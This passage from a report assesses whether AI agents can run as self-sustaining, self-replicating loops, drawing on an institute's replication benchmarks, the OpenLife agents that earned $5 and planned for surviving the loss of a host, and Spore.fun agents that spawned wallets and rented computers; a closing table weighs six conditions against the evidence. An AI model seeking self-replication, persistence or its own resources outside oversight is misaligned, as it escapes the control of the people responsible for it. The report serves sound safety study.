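The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and a real attempt would have to complete several stages in a row without being noticed. A high average success rate across stages can therefore overstate a model's chance of completing them all. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it had a 90% chance at the first two and 30% at the last two, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of completing all four would drop to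 about 7%. These percentages are illustrative, as the institute did not measure complete attempts in this way.

The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves without being asked. Its scores are probably out of date, because they cover models released up to October 2025 and later models are considerably better at long software tasks. Higher scores still wouldn't show how well models that succeed in a simplified test would do on the internet.

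OpenLife suggests that benchmark performance may carry over badly to real life. The institute found that models were relatively good at obtaining money and computing power, yet OpenLife's agents, most of them on newer models, earned $5 in twelve weeks. This may be partly because a benchmark gives the model a specific task, whereas sami had to decide what to sell and find someone who wanted it. The methods may also matter, since a test can count money as obtained even if the same approach would soon get an account closed in real life.

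Spore.fun's agents reproduced mainly because people had written a routine for it. When a coin reached the threshold, the routine created a new wallet and coin and copied the parent's settings. The language model didn't have to work out how to do this or copy its own weights. Moving to another computer could be equally simple for an agent that buys its model calls from a company, since it would only need to move its files and harness. It would still depend on that company for the calls.

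### The six conditions compared with the evidence

No agent in these trials has met all the conditions for a self-sustaining loop at once. The best evidence for each condition comes from different agents, so success in one row of the table can't make up for failure in another. "Met with help" means people supplied part of what the condition requires.

| Condition | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
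| The agent arranges its next call | OpenLife's agents set their own heartbeat intervals, using a scheduler that people had installed | Met |
| The next session receives the agent's state undamaged | OpenLife's agents kept files and memory graphs for weeks, while people repaired failures | Met with help |
| Something leads each session to keep the loop going | OpenLife's agents looked for ways to earn and made plans for surviving the loss of a host, but the researchers had rewritten their instructions to favour persistence | Met with help |
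| Income or a reserve covers the costs | OpenLife's agents made one $5 sale; Spore.fun's original agent held about $114,000 after nearly five months; Automaton has no audited figures | Not met through sales; apparently met for a time through speculation |
| The agent keeps access to a machine and a model | Spore.fun's agents rented their own computers, through a network whose team had launched the experiment | Met with help |
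| The agent repairs or replaces what breaks | OpenLife's software wrote some missing scripts, but people handled other repairs; models in RepliBench struggled to copy themselves and keep access | Repairs met with help; replacement on a new machine not shown in real conditions |
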